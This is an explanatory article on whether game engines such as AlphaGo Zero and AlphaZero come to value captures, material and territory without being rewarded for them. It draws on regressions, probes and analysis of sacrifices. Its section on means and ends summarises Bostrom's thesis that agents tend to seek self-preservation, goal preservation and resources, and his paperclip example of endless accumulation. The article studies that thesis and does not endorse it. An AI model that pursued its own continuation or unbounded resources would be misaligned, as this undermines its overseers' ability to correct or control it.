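# Captures, material and territory as convergent instrumental subgoals in game engines

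## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AlphaGo Zero, a program published by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its training rewarded only winning. It still came to play for the intermediate things human players care about: capturing the opponent's stones, keeping its own stones safe and surrounding empty ground.

The pattern resembles *instrumental convergence*, the claim in the philosophy of AI that agents with many different goals will seek the same means, such as resources. Game engines (programs that play chess, Go and similar games) let researchers test the claim on a small scale, because the designers know exactly what they rewarded and anyone can count stones and pieces. But an engine has one goal, and the claim covers many, so the resemblance could be superficial.

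### Three days of self-play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a training run of about three days that began with random moves and produced 4.9 million games. The paper prints the first 80 moves of three of these games, with a comment on each. The game from hour 3 "focuses greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner". By hour 19 the program had learned the fundamentals of life and death (whether a group of stones can escape capture for good), influence (the advantage that well-placed stones give in the open area around them) and territory. The game from hour 70 has several battles and a complicated ko fight (a contest over a point that each player could otherwise retake forever), and White wins by half a point. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion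 Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

The comments describe one fast game per stage, played at about 0.4 seconds a move. Nobody counted captures hour by hour, and "greedily" is an expert's impression of a game record. That impression is an informed one, since the European champion Fan Hui is a co-author, but the timeline is more a reason to ask the question than evidence that answers it.

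Two details make the timeline hard to dismiss, though. AlphaGo Zero saw no human games, so it can't have copied a focus on captures from people. It also learned in a different order from people. Ladders, which are running capture sequences that may cross the whole board, are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training. Its early play tried to capture stones without this standard technique.

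### How players win at chess and Go

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer. Games can also end in a draw, for instance when the same position occurs three times. *Material* means the pieces a player still has on the board, usually weighted by *piece value*, which is a piece's worth measured in pawns. The traditional values are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen, so a player who gives up a rook for a knight loses material worth two pawns. Neither material nor piece value is part of the rules that decide who wins. A player with only a king and a queen can checkmate an opponent who has far more pieces, and the win counts the same as any other.

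In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19, and the stones never move. When a connected group has no empty point left next to it, the opponent captures it and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass. *Territory* is the empty points a player has surrounded, which count towards the score. White receives extra points, called *komi*, because Black moves first. In the matches Silver and colleagues staged, the komi was 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. The *margin* is the size of a player's lead, during the game or at its end, in points or in material.

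Whether captures in Go are worth points in themselves depends on the scoring rules. Japanese rules give a point for each captured stone. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of the Chinese method, in which a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they enclose. Under those rules a capture earns no points in itself and helps only because it frees space on the board and makes the capturing player's neighbouring stones safer.

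Human players use material and territory to judge positions because the result is too far ahead to calculate. A chess player can't follow every line to checkmate, but can see at once that one side has an extra rook, and that side usually wins. Extra pieces attack and defend more squares, and an extra pawn may reach the far side of the board and become a queen. In Go, counting territory in the middle of the game gives a rough forecast of the final score. These guides have exceptions, and strong players give up pieces or stones when they see something better.

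Programmers used to write the same guides into their engines by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, evaluated a position by adding up weighted features chosen by people, including point values for material, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero, the program introduced in the paper, extends AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and contains no such list. It received the rules, a grid-shaped encoding of the board and a few technical settings.

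### How the training works

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are *outcome-trained engines*, meaning game programs whose training reward depends only on whether the game was won, drawn or lost. Both repeat the same training loop.

1. A neural network, with random settings at the start, takes in a position. It puts out a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a number *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The part that produces *v* is the *value network*. In these programs it shares most of its layers with the part that proposes moves.
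2. The program plays a game against itself, which is *self-play*. Before each move it runs a *search*, looking ahead through possible moves and replies: 1,600 simulated lines in AlphaGo Zero, 800 in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation follows moves whose average value so far is high, or which the network thinks likely and the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value goes into the average of every move on the way there. The program then plays a move that the search has visited often.
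3. When the game is over, the rules supply the result, *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. The program attaches *z* to every position of the game, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training changes the network's settings so that *v* comes closer to *z* and *p* comes closer to the search's own preferences among the moves.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the loop starts again.

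Step 4 minimises a single quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the move probabilities **p** match **π**, the share of search visits each move received. The third penalizes large values of the network's parameters *θ*. The formula has no term for stones, pieces or points.

Captures can still gain value through the first term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in early self-play a side that has just captured a large group goes on to win 70 games in 100. The value that minimises the squared error for such positions is the average result, 0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If the positions before the capture were even, their value is 0. The estimate now rises when the search finds a large capture, so the search favours moves that lead to one, and the next batch of games contains more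 capturing, even though captures are not rewarded directly.

The same mechanism probably explains the beginner's phase at hour 3. When both sides play almost at random, the side that grabs stones rarely loses for neglecting the rest of the board. The opponent is always a copy of the program, and once it learns to exploit that neglect, greedy positions start to lose and the program lowers its estimate of their value. Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is the natural one given the self-play loop.

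In Go, *v* expresses the *win probability*, the engine's estimate of its chance of winning from a position, on a different scale. With only wins and losses, the expected result is twice that probability minus 1, so a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. Chess also has draws, so a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. AlphaZero therefore estimates the expected result, and "win probability" is a loose name for this estimate in chess.

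Step 3 discards the margin of victory, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty both enter the training data as +1. AlphaGo Zero also resigned most self-play games that it judged clearly lost, so those games never reached a final count.

Leaving captures out of the reward follows a standard rule of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The rule is that the reward should specify the goal and leave the program to discover how to reach it. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with chess in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre. If the designer rewards captures, the program may find a way to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game".

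### Means, ends and convergence

An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach a further goal. The same act can be instrumental in one setting and the final goal in another. For example, Go teachers sometimes start beginners on a simplified game in which the first player to capture a stone wins, whereas in ordinary Go a capture is at most a means to winning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the broader idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposes that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for many different final goals and in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and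 acquiring resources. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, sums up the position as being humble about what a superintelligence would ultimately want, but less so about the means it would use.

A *convergent instrumental subgoal* is an instrumental subgoal that serves a wide range of final goals. Gaining material or territory looks most like resource acquisition, the last entry on Bostrom's list, because both are resources within the game, and a player with more of them can do more.

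Bostrom's argument fits game engines imperfectly in two ways. He mainly has in mind an agent that works out for itself which means would serve its ends, and he expects more intelligent agents to do this more reliably. AlphaGo Zero's value network does no such reasoning. It is trained to predict game results, so it assigns higher value to whatever correlates with winning. Bostrom also warns that competition between agents of similar power complicates his argument, since it may leave nothing worth acquiring. Chess and Go between equals are this kind of competition, and they are also zero-sum.

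### The tests

To count as a small case of instrumental convergence, the engine's interest in captures, material or territory has to pass four tests.

1. **The reward did not pay for it.** Material in chess passes easily, since the result depends on checkmate and draws. Captures in Go pass too, under the scoring that AlphaGo Zero used. Territory is an awkward case, because the rules work out the winner by counting it. The reward does depend on territory, but only on which side of a threshold the count falls.
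2. **The engine values it.** "Values" needs a meaning that suits a machine: other things being equal, the engine's estimate of the result goes up when it has more of the thing. A comment on one game can't establish that. Researchers have better instruments, including small models that read a concept such as material out of a network's internal activations.
3. **The engine values it as a means.** An engine that treats material as a means will give it up when doing so improves the chance of winning. One with a fixed liking for material will hang on to it and lose games. The value network puts out a single number, with no label to separate means from ends, so the evidence has to come from cases in which material and winning pull apart.
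4. **The same means serves other goals.** Two outcome-trained engines that both prize material don't show convergence in Bostrom's sense, because both are playing to win. Agreement between engines and human players doesn't show it either, and for the same reason. The test needs different aims on the same board, or a general argument about what most goals require. Mathematicians and philosophers have offered formal theorems of that kind, and critics have disputed how far they reach.

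An engine could pass all four without showing how much of the thing it seeks. An agent might seek material only until the win is safe, or it might keep collecting it. A *success-probability maximizer* picks whatever gives the highest chance of success, regardless of the margin. A *score maximizer* chooses a larger margin over a smaller one. AlphaGo Zero's training pushes it towards the first type, and this sometimes shows in its play as a *slack move*, which gives up margin without losing the win.

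In an invented example, White is winning a Go game that is nearly over, and the last open area is worth four points to whoever plays there first. If White takes it, White wins by 12.5 points. If White instead adds a stone to a group that is already safe, Black takes the area and White wins by 8.5. The second choice is a slack move. A score maximizer would never knowingly play it, but the two moves are equally good for a success-probability maximizer if both are certain to win. An engine may choose the smaller win for several reasons, some of them unrelated to safety.

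Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead to unlimited accumulation, the opposite of slack. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps acquiring resources for more checks as long as checking uses up nothing it values and it has no better use for them. A Go engine that gives up four points when far ahead looks, at first sight, like a counterexample.

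## Checking that an engine values material or territory without being rewarded for it

The first step is to read how the designers built and trained the engine, which is enough to establish whether they rewarded it for material or territory. The second is to measure whether the engine values either one. The reading comes first because an engine whose designers gave it piece values will naturally have them, so measuring them would not show what emerges from playing to win.

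### How human heuristics get into an engine

The most direct way is to write the heuristic into the program. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed that a computer score a position with a formula. Written in terms of the differences between the two sides, it is:

score = 200*k* + 9*q* + 5*r* + 3(*b* + *n*) + *p* − 0.5*w* + 0.1*m* + …

Each letter is White's count minus Black's. The first six cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, *w* covers three kinds of weak pawn, and *m* covers legal moves. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon left open. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight, and White has one more weak pawn and five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, equivalent to two extra pawns. The king is worth 200, more than any collection of other pieces, so that the formula accounts for checkmate.

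Shannon took the piece weights from the maxims of good players, which he regarded as generalizations from many games with only "a kind of statistical validity". The 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough estimates. Following every line to the end of the game would be exact but impractical. He calculated that, at a million lines a second, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. A program built on the formula fails the first test because the formula itself adds up the pieces.

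A program that learns can also fail this check. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that improved with practice at checkers, where the aim is to leave the opponent unable to move. The program could adjust the weights of many terms in its scoring formula, but Samuel fixed the sign of one term himself, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He notes that with that sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He describes the term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. He had tried more abstract ways of scoring positions, without the usual checkers concepts, but none had worked.

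An engine's starting values can also build in a preference for material, though less obviously. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver gave their chess program KnightCap piece values at the outset, set every other weight to zero and let it learn from games on the internet. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games, but the experiment can't show that piece values emerge unaided, because the program started with them. Beal and Smith (1997) came closer to showing this with a chess program that learned only from games against itself and started with every type of piece valued at 1. However, its evaluation only counted pieces, so material was the only thing it could learn to value.

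Designers can also put heuristics into the inputs. The survey *Chess AI* cites NeuroChess, an early neural chess engine whose inputs included the number of weak pawns and the relative position of the knight and queen. The move-choosing network in the first version of AlphaGo (2016) began by imitating expert games, and its inputs included the number of stones a move would capture and whether a ladder would work. If that program favoured captures, it might have been copying people. AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and the special inputs.

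Some engines learn by self-play but train on more than the result. KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019, uses no human games, but its network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end and what the final score will be. Its self-play reward also includes a term for the score. Finding a map of territory inside KataGo would therefore only confirm that this training worked.

Stockfish is harder to classify. In 2020 its developers replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. They trained the early networks to reproduce scores from Stockfish's own search, which used the hand-written evaluation and its piece values. By 2023 they were training largely on positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Leela learns from game results, so the piece values in a later Stockfish network may ultimately come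 from those results. But the Stockfish network learns to match Leela's scores, and examining Stockfish alone couldn't separate the influence of game results from that of Leela's scoring.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero pass, though two details of AlphaZero's training are worth checking, starting with the input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes it as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. Twelve mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand. Others record the preceding positions, repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. The network can therefore tell a queen from a pawn and could easily count both, but nothing in the input gives a queen a higher value than a pawn.

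The other detail is that, in the training runs McGrath and colleagues studied, the program could resign in 80% of its self-play games once its expected score fell to 5% or less. The recorded result of a resigned game comes from the network's own evaluation, so a mistake in that evaluation could reinforce itself. If the network overrated an extra rook, the side without it might resign, and the training data would then record a win for the side with the rook. The program played the other 20% of games to the end, where the rules decide the result, and that should keep such errors in check. In any case, resignation could only amplify the value the network already placed on rooks.

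| Engine | What entered besides the result of the game | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's design | Piece values in the formula | No |
| Samuel's checkers program | A fixed sign for piece advantage | No |
| KnightCap | Starting piece values | No |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, inputs about captures and ladders | No |
| KataGo | Training targets for ownership and score | Not for territory |
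| Stockfish's networks | Scores from its own older evaluation or from Leela | No |
| Beal and Smith's program | An evaluation made only of piece counts, each piece starting at 1 | In part |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | None found | Yes |

### Recovering piece values by regression

A regression finds the weights that make a simple formula match a set of observations as closely as possible. To recover an engine's piece values, a researcher collects thousands of positions and records, for each, how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. The researcher then looks for the weights on these differences that best reproduce the engine's value *v*. Because *v* always lies between −1 and +1, the formula passes the weighted sum through a curve that flattens towards both ends, the hyperbolic tangent:

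*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*)

Here each *d* is a difference in piece count, each *w* is the weight to be found, and *b* is a constant that accounts for any general advantage of having the move. The following invented example has only pawns and knights and sets *b* to zero.

| Position | Pawn difference | Knight difference | Engine's value *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0.20 |
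| B | 0 | +1 | 0.54 |
| C | −2 | +1 | 0.20 |

A pawn weight of 0.2 and a knight weight of 0.6 fit all three rows. tanh(0.2) is about 0.20, tanh(0.6) is about 0.54, and in position C the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which again gives about 0.20. Dividing the knight's weight by the pawn's makes a knight worth three pawns. The researcher infers this value from the fit, so the engine needn't contain it as a separate number.

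Real positions usually don't fit exactly. Suppose a fourth position also has an extra knight, but *v* is only 0.10 because the player's king is exposed. No pair of weights fits all four positions, so the researcher has to choose how to measure the closest fit. Minimizing the sum of squared errors lowers the knight's weight because of the odd position, while minimizing the sum of absolute errors keeps the weight at the value that fits most positions.

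The same regression also works on game results, but it then measures how much an extra knight helped the players in those games. It can show that knights help to win even if the engine ignores them. To show that an engine values material, the regression has to use the engine's own evaluations.

It is hard to measure how much an engine values material "other things being equal", because a player with more pieces usually has more moves and threats too. A regression on piece counts alone therefore credits material with the value of those advantages as well. Adding mobility, threats and king safety to the regression helps separate their value from material's, but it can also understate the value of material, since an extra rook helps partly by giving the player more moves. The weight on material then measures only what an extra piece is worth beyond the other listed advantages.

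### Piece values learned from scratch in the 1990s

In Beal and Smith's experiment, the program learned the piece values by temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction on the one that follows it. Smith's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (1999), gives the details.

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it looks four single moves ahead, two by each side, continuing further where captures are in progress, and scores the positions it reaches by material alone. It chooses at random among moves that score equally well, so that the games vary.
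2. It turns the material balance *x* into a predicted chance of winning, *P* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). With a pawn worth 0.60, being two pawns ahead gives *x* = 1.2 and a predicted chance of 77%.
3. After the game it compares each prediction with the next one, and the last prediction with the actual result.
4. It then changes every piece value according to those differences.

For the prediction made at move *t*, the change to the weights *w* is

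Δ*w*ₜ = *α*(*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ) Σₖ *λ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*P*ₖ

where *k* runs over all moves up to *t*. The gradient ∇*P*ₖ measures how much the prediction at move *k* would have risen if a given piece had been worth slightly more. *α* sets the size of the change and was 0.05. *λ*, at 0.95, makes recent positions count for more than distant ones. Suppose White is a knight ahead, has a predicted chance of 60% and goes on to win. The predictions have to climb from 0.6 to 1, and each upward step raises the value of a knight. If White loses instead, the steps go down and the knight's value falls. The only outside information is the result.

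Smith ran the experiment five times, with 10,000 games in each run. The queen's lead over the other pieces appeared quickly, and the order of all the pieces was in place after a few hundred games. The final values below, in pawns, are averages over the last fifth of each run.

| Piece | Starting value | Final values across the five runs | Textbook value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 1 | 2.56 to 3.01 | 3 |
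| Bishop | 1 | 3.13 to 3.62 | 3 |
| Rook | 1 | 4.57 to 5.29 | 5 |
| Queen | 1 | 11.00 to 12.76 | 9 |

Smith then played each learned set of values against the textbook values in a match of 2,000 games between otherwise identical programs. The learned values scored 58% or 59% every time. The result is slightly less clear because the matches themselves sometimes rewarded material. If a game was unfinished after 200 moves by each side, it counted as a win for a player whom both programs judged to be ahead on material.

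Starting every piece at a value of 1 biased the program towards material from the first game. This bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because training moved the values freely in both directions. Before conversion into pawns, the pawn's value fell from 1 to between 0.53 and 0.60, while the queen's rose above 6. In a later paper, Beal and Smith also learned from self-play with all weights starting at zero, using a separate weight for each piece on each square.

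Smith's failed runs are the most informative. The program learned nothing useful in 10,000 games when it chose its moves at random, and it learned slowly and erratically when it looked only one move ahead without following captures through. Smith's explanation is that a player who won material played too badly to reliably turn it into a win, so material hardly predicted the result. If that is right, material becomes more valuable as a player gets better at using it, as we would expect if it is a means to winning rather than something with a fixed value under the rules.

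The learned values also depended on how far the program looked ahead. With searches of two, four or six single moves, a knight came out at 2.7 to 2.9 pawns and a queen at 10.7 to 11.5. With one, three or five, the knight came out at 1.8 to 2.1 and the queen at 7.3 to 8.1. Smith thinks the cause is a bias for or against the side to move, depending on whose turn it is when the search stops. A piece value recovered this way therefore describes a particular engine with a particular search, and small departures from the conventional 3, 5 or 9 don't mean much.

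### AlphaZero's piece values during training

Beal and Smith showed that a program given information only about the pieces can learn their values from game results alone. AlphaZero's network had no such restriction and could have evaluated positions in terms unlike any people use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) applied the regression to that network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the 2021 preprint. The team, mainly from DeepMind and Google, included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

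The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved copies of the network along the way and fitted a separate set of weights to each copy. The test positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. AlphaZero never trained on those games. The researchers only gave it the positions and recorded *v*, so the weights describe how AlphaZero evaluates positions, not how the human games ended. For the piece values, they used positions in which the two sides had different numbers of at least one type of piece.

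The fitted weights, divided by the pawn's weight, moved towards the commonly accepted values and were close to them after 128,000 steps. The researchers repeated the analysis on three training runs with different random starts. The central result for the second test is that an engine trained without human games or a reward for material came to value the pieces roughly as chess books do.

The close match with the textbook values of 3, 5 and 9 is slightly less independent than it looks. McGrath and colleagues write in the preprint that they minimised the plain errors because squaring them "systematically underestimated piece weights", and calling a weight underestimated requires some prior idea of the right value. This doesn't threaten the finding that AlphaZero gives pieces positive and unequal values.

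A second regression put material into competition with other things people care about. It used six scores from Stockfish 8, the old hand-written version: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space, and imbalance, which adjusts for the particular combination of pieces each side has. The researchers scaled the six so that their weights were comparable. Combined with the team's observations of AlphaZero's openings, the results give this sequence:

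| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No score had a weight reliably different from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space gained weights reliably different from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility did so too, but stayed small |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learned most of material's importance |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility grew substantially |
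| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves replaced nearly random ones |
| 128,000 | Piece values came close to the accepted ones |

In the preprint, material begins to matter at 16,000 steps, while space matters only late and has a low weight. The journal version detects smaller weights earlier, possibly because it adds a test of statistical significance. Material comes first in both versions, but in the journal version space begins to matter at the same time.

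McGrath and colleagues claim that subtler concepts emerge after material, and that the network then learns to trade one advantage against another. They do not claim that king safety takes over from material. The weights in the second regression can also mislead when compared across stages of training, because a network that grows more confident in general gives values nearer to −1 and +1, and this alone raises every weight. Comparing material with king safety at the same step is therefore safer than comparing material with itself at two different steps.

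Kramnik's assessment supports the order. Before he had seen the other results, he studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000, and Kramnik judged that the earlier copy had only a crude understanding of material and lost by misjudging exchanges. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. The copy from step 128,000 sometimes accepted pieces that its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended well, kept the extra material and won with it. His observations add to the regressions because they cover play with search, whereas the regressions examine the network's estimate of a position before any search.

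### What probes found inside the network

The regressions use only the network's single output. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a named concept from the network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. AlphaZero's network has 20 such layers with 16,384 activations each.

For each concept, each layer and each saved copy of the network, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe on up to 100,000 positions. The concepts were components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 that the team wrote itself, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For a concept with a numerical value *c*, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations, and training looks for the weights **w** that minimise

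(**w** · **z** − *c*)² + *λ*|**w**|

averaged over the positions, where **z** is the list of activations together with a constant. The *λ* here has nothing to do with the one in temporal-difference learning. It sets a penalty on large weights, which forces the probe to rely on a small share of the activations. The network itself stays unchanged. The researchers then tested each probe on 30,000 other positions and reported *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. A score of 1 means a perfect reading, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

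A probe could in principle compute a concept that the network itself never computed. The penalty limits this. The researchers also ran probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels to see how much a probe could achieve without help from training.

Probe accuracy for many concepts was low at first, rose quickly from about training step 32,000, and increased over roughly the first ten layers. After 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer on predicted Stockfish's total score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe can read the number of pieces one side has from the raw input, where the pieces are marked, but can read the difference between the two sides only after training. Since the probe can use only a few activations, the network must have represented this difference compactly.

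After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers. This is the only clear decline the study describes for material, and it doesn't show that AlphaZero came to value pieces less. Stockfish's score includes adjustments for the position, and AlphaZero may have come to value pieces differently. The network may also have used the information early and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

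The team also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board at that moment and leaves the coming capture to the search. AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account already, so its valuation of material goes beyond a count of the pieces on the board.

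### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A probe could probably read material from AlphaZero's internal activations even if the engine didn't value material. The network has to propose legal moves, so it must keep track of where the pieces are through all its layers, and the material balance can be calculated from that information. A good probe score for material is therefore weak evidence that material affects the engine's choices.

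The network encoded the imbalance score, but as far as anyone can tell its evaluation made no direct use of it. Probes could read the score from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. In the regression on *v*, the score's weight was tiny at 32,000 steps and soon returned to about zero.

A probe may also have detected something that merely correlates with the concept, such as the number of squares a player's pieces attack. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and can't separate a concept from features that closely track it. Testing on new positions doesn't help, because the correlation will usually hold there too.

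The regression on *v* is stronger evidence, because the search uses *v* to choose moves. If *v* rises with material, the engine will tend to choose lines that win material. The regression doesn't show whether the pieces themselves raise *v* or something correlated with them does.

Interventions can close that gap. The simplest is to remove a knight from one side in thousands of positions and record how far *v* falls. This comes close to the definition of valuing used here, since everything else on the board stays the same. The edit would also have to cover the earlier positions that the network receives, or the knight would seem to vanish mid-game. Even so, a single piece does many things at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king and is open to capture. Moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so one fact can't be changed without the other.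 Averaging over many positions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A researcher can also edit the network instead of the board. A probe for material identifies the direction in the activations along which the material score increases. Pushing the activations in that direction, with the board unchanged, should change the network's output as an extra piece would. If *v* rises and the preferred moves change accordingly (for example, towards trading pieces, as players who are ahead usually do), the network is using the information. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a sensible control, because any large disturbance may change the output. McGrath and colleagues discuss this kind of experiment and warn that it may put the network into a state that no real position produces,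 where its output means little. They also mention a parallel study of an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex, which tested whether the program used concepts as well as whether it represented them.

The evidence that AlphaZero values material comes mostly from the regressions and from games like those Kramnik studied, with some support from the probes. An editing experiment would strengthen the case, but it seems unlikely to overturn the conclusion, since the regressions, the games and the much simpler program of the 1990s all support it.

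### Captures and territory in Go

These measurements all come from chess and would need changes to work in Go. The nearest equivalent would be to regress AlphaGo Zero's value estimate on the difference in territory. Late in the game that regression is bound to succeed, because the rules decide the winner by counting, so any network that predicts results well must track the count. A more revealing test would use the first half of the game, when most territory is still provisional. But that test needs a formula for who is likely to own which points, which reintroduces human judgement into the measurement.

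This is easier to check for captures. AlphaGo Zero's scoring rules give no points for captured stones, and its network receives only the positions after the last few moves, not a count of captured stones. It therefore has no way to value a past capture for its own sake. The version that chased stones after three hours of training must have been responding to something on the board.

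## Checking that the engine values these things only as means to winning

An engine that values material only as a means to winning will give it up when it stops helping. Many sacrifices, moves that give away material for some other advantage, are still weak evidence that an engine values material this way. An engine that valued only material would also give up a pawn to win a rook ten moves later, if it looked that far ahead. And an engine that valued material for its own sake could still sacrifice it if it valued winning more.

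A formula makes the second possibility precise. Suppose an engine ranked its moves by

*E* + *εM*

where *E* is the expected result between −1 and +1, *M* is the engine's material lead in pawns, and *ε* is a fixed liking for material. If the engine gives up six pawns' worth of material to turn a certain loss into a certain draw, *E* rises by 1, so *ε* can't be more than 1/6. That still leaves room for a considerable liking. If it gives up three pawns' worth to raise *E* from 0.10 to 0.13, *ε* can't be more than 0.01. Sacrifices for small gains are therefore more informative than spectacular ones. Positions in which extra material can't change the result are better still, because any liking for it would show there directly.

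### AlphaZero's sacrifices

DeepMind wrote in its 2018 article *AlphaZero* that the finished program "seems to place less value on 'material'" and sacrifices pieces early for gains that come only much later. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, thought that it tried to keep its own pieces active and restrict its opponent's.

This can be true even though McGrath and colleagues recovered near-textbook piece values from AlphaZero. Those values are ratios to the value of a pawn, so they would stay the same if AlphaZero gave every piece half as much weight relative to activity or king safety. They are also averages, which don't show how far the engine departs from them in a particular position.

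Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied some of these departures in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that appear in its games but not in human games, and turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In several puzzles, AlphaZero's moves favour space and active pieces over material. In one, White is a pawn down and could try to win it back, but AlphaZero advances its kingside pawns instead because Black has no way to become active.

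The most telling example is a line from AlphaZero's search in which White gives up its queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. White first moves a bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. White then retreats the bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after the queen sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it is still on h7. The material is the same in both cases, so a piece count can't explain why AlphaZero provokes the pawn advance.

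Schut and colleagues chose positions that were difficult and unlike human play, so these positions can't show how often AlphaZero neglects material. They observed a reduced emphasis on material and conjecture that AlphaZero never absorbed the rules of thumb that human players learn as beginners. They call captures "instrumental goals" on the way to the result, but their method assumes this and they didn't test it.

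### A queen for a draw

An engine that valued material for its own sake could still make sacrifices that it later wins back. A game that Leela played as Black against Stockfish in April 2025 rules out this explanation for one sacrifice. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Stockfish had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, was about to win another pawn, and rated its position as practically won.

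1. On move 47, Leela captured on f5 with its queen, and Stockfish took the queen with a pawn. White now had a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight. By the traditional piece values, White's lead had grown from about one pawn to about seven.
2. Leela put its bishop on f6 and later brought its king to d8 and its knight to f8. White's queen and rooks had no square through which to enter Black's position. Chess players call such a defence a *fortress*: the stronger side can't break it, whatever its extra material.
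3. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves. On move 83 it sacrificed a rook to open the position, but Leela's pieces still covered every square that the queen could have used to get in.
4. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

Leela never recovered the material, so a plan to collect more of it later can't explain the sacrifice. An engine that kept its queen would probably have lost. But the sacrifice is of the spectacular kind, because Leela gave up about six pawns' worth of material to avoid a loss. By the formula above, it is consistent with an *ε* of up to about 1/6.

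### Material helps to win, while territory is part of winning

Material in chess helps a player win but isn't counted in the result, much as money helps a candidate gain votes but isn't counted in an election. Territory at the end of a Go game is like the votes, because it is counted to decide the winner.

Under AlphaGo Zero's rules, let *S* be Black's stones and enclosed points minus White's. With a komi of 7.5, the result for Black is

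*z* = +1 if *S* > 7.5, and −1 otherwise.

A network that learns to track *S* is learning what winning consists of, whereas a chess network has to learn from experience that an extra rook usually leads to a win. If an engine values finished territory, that is therefore weaker evidence that it discovered a subgoal for itself.

Unfinished territory is closer to chess material. The opponent can still invade an area that a player has loosely surrounded on move 60, so its worth depends on later play, and an engine that values it is relying on a forecast. The same is true of early captures, but a capture near the end can also change *S* directly, because stones left on the board count for their owner.

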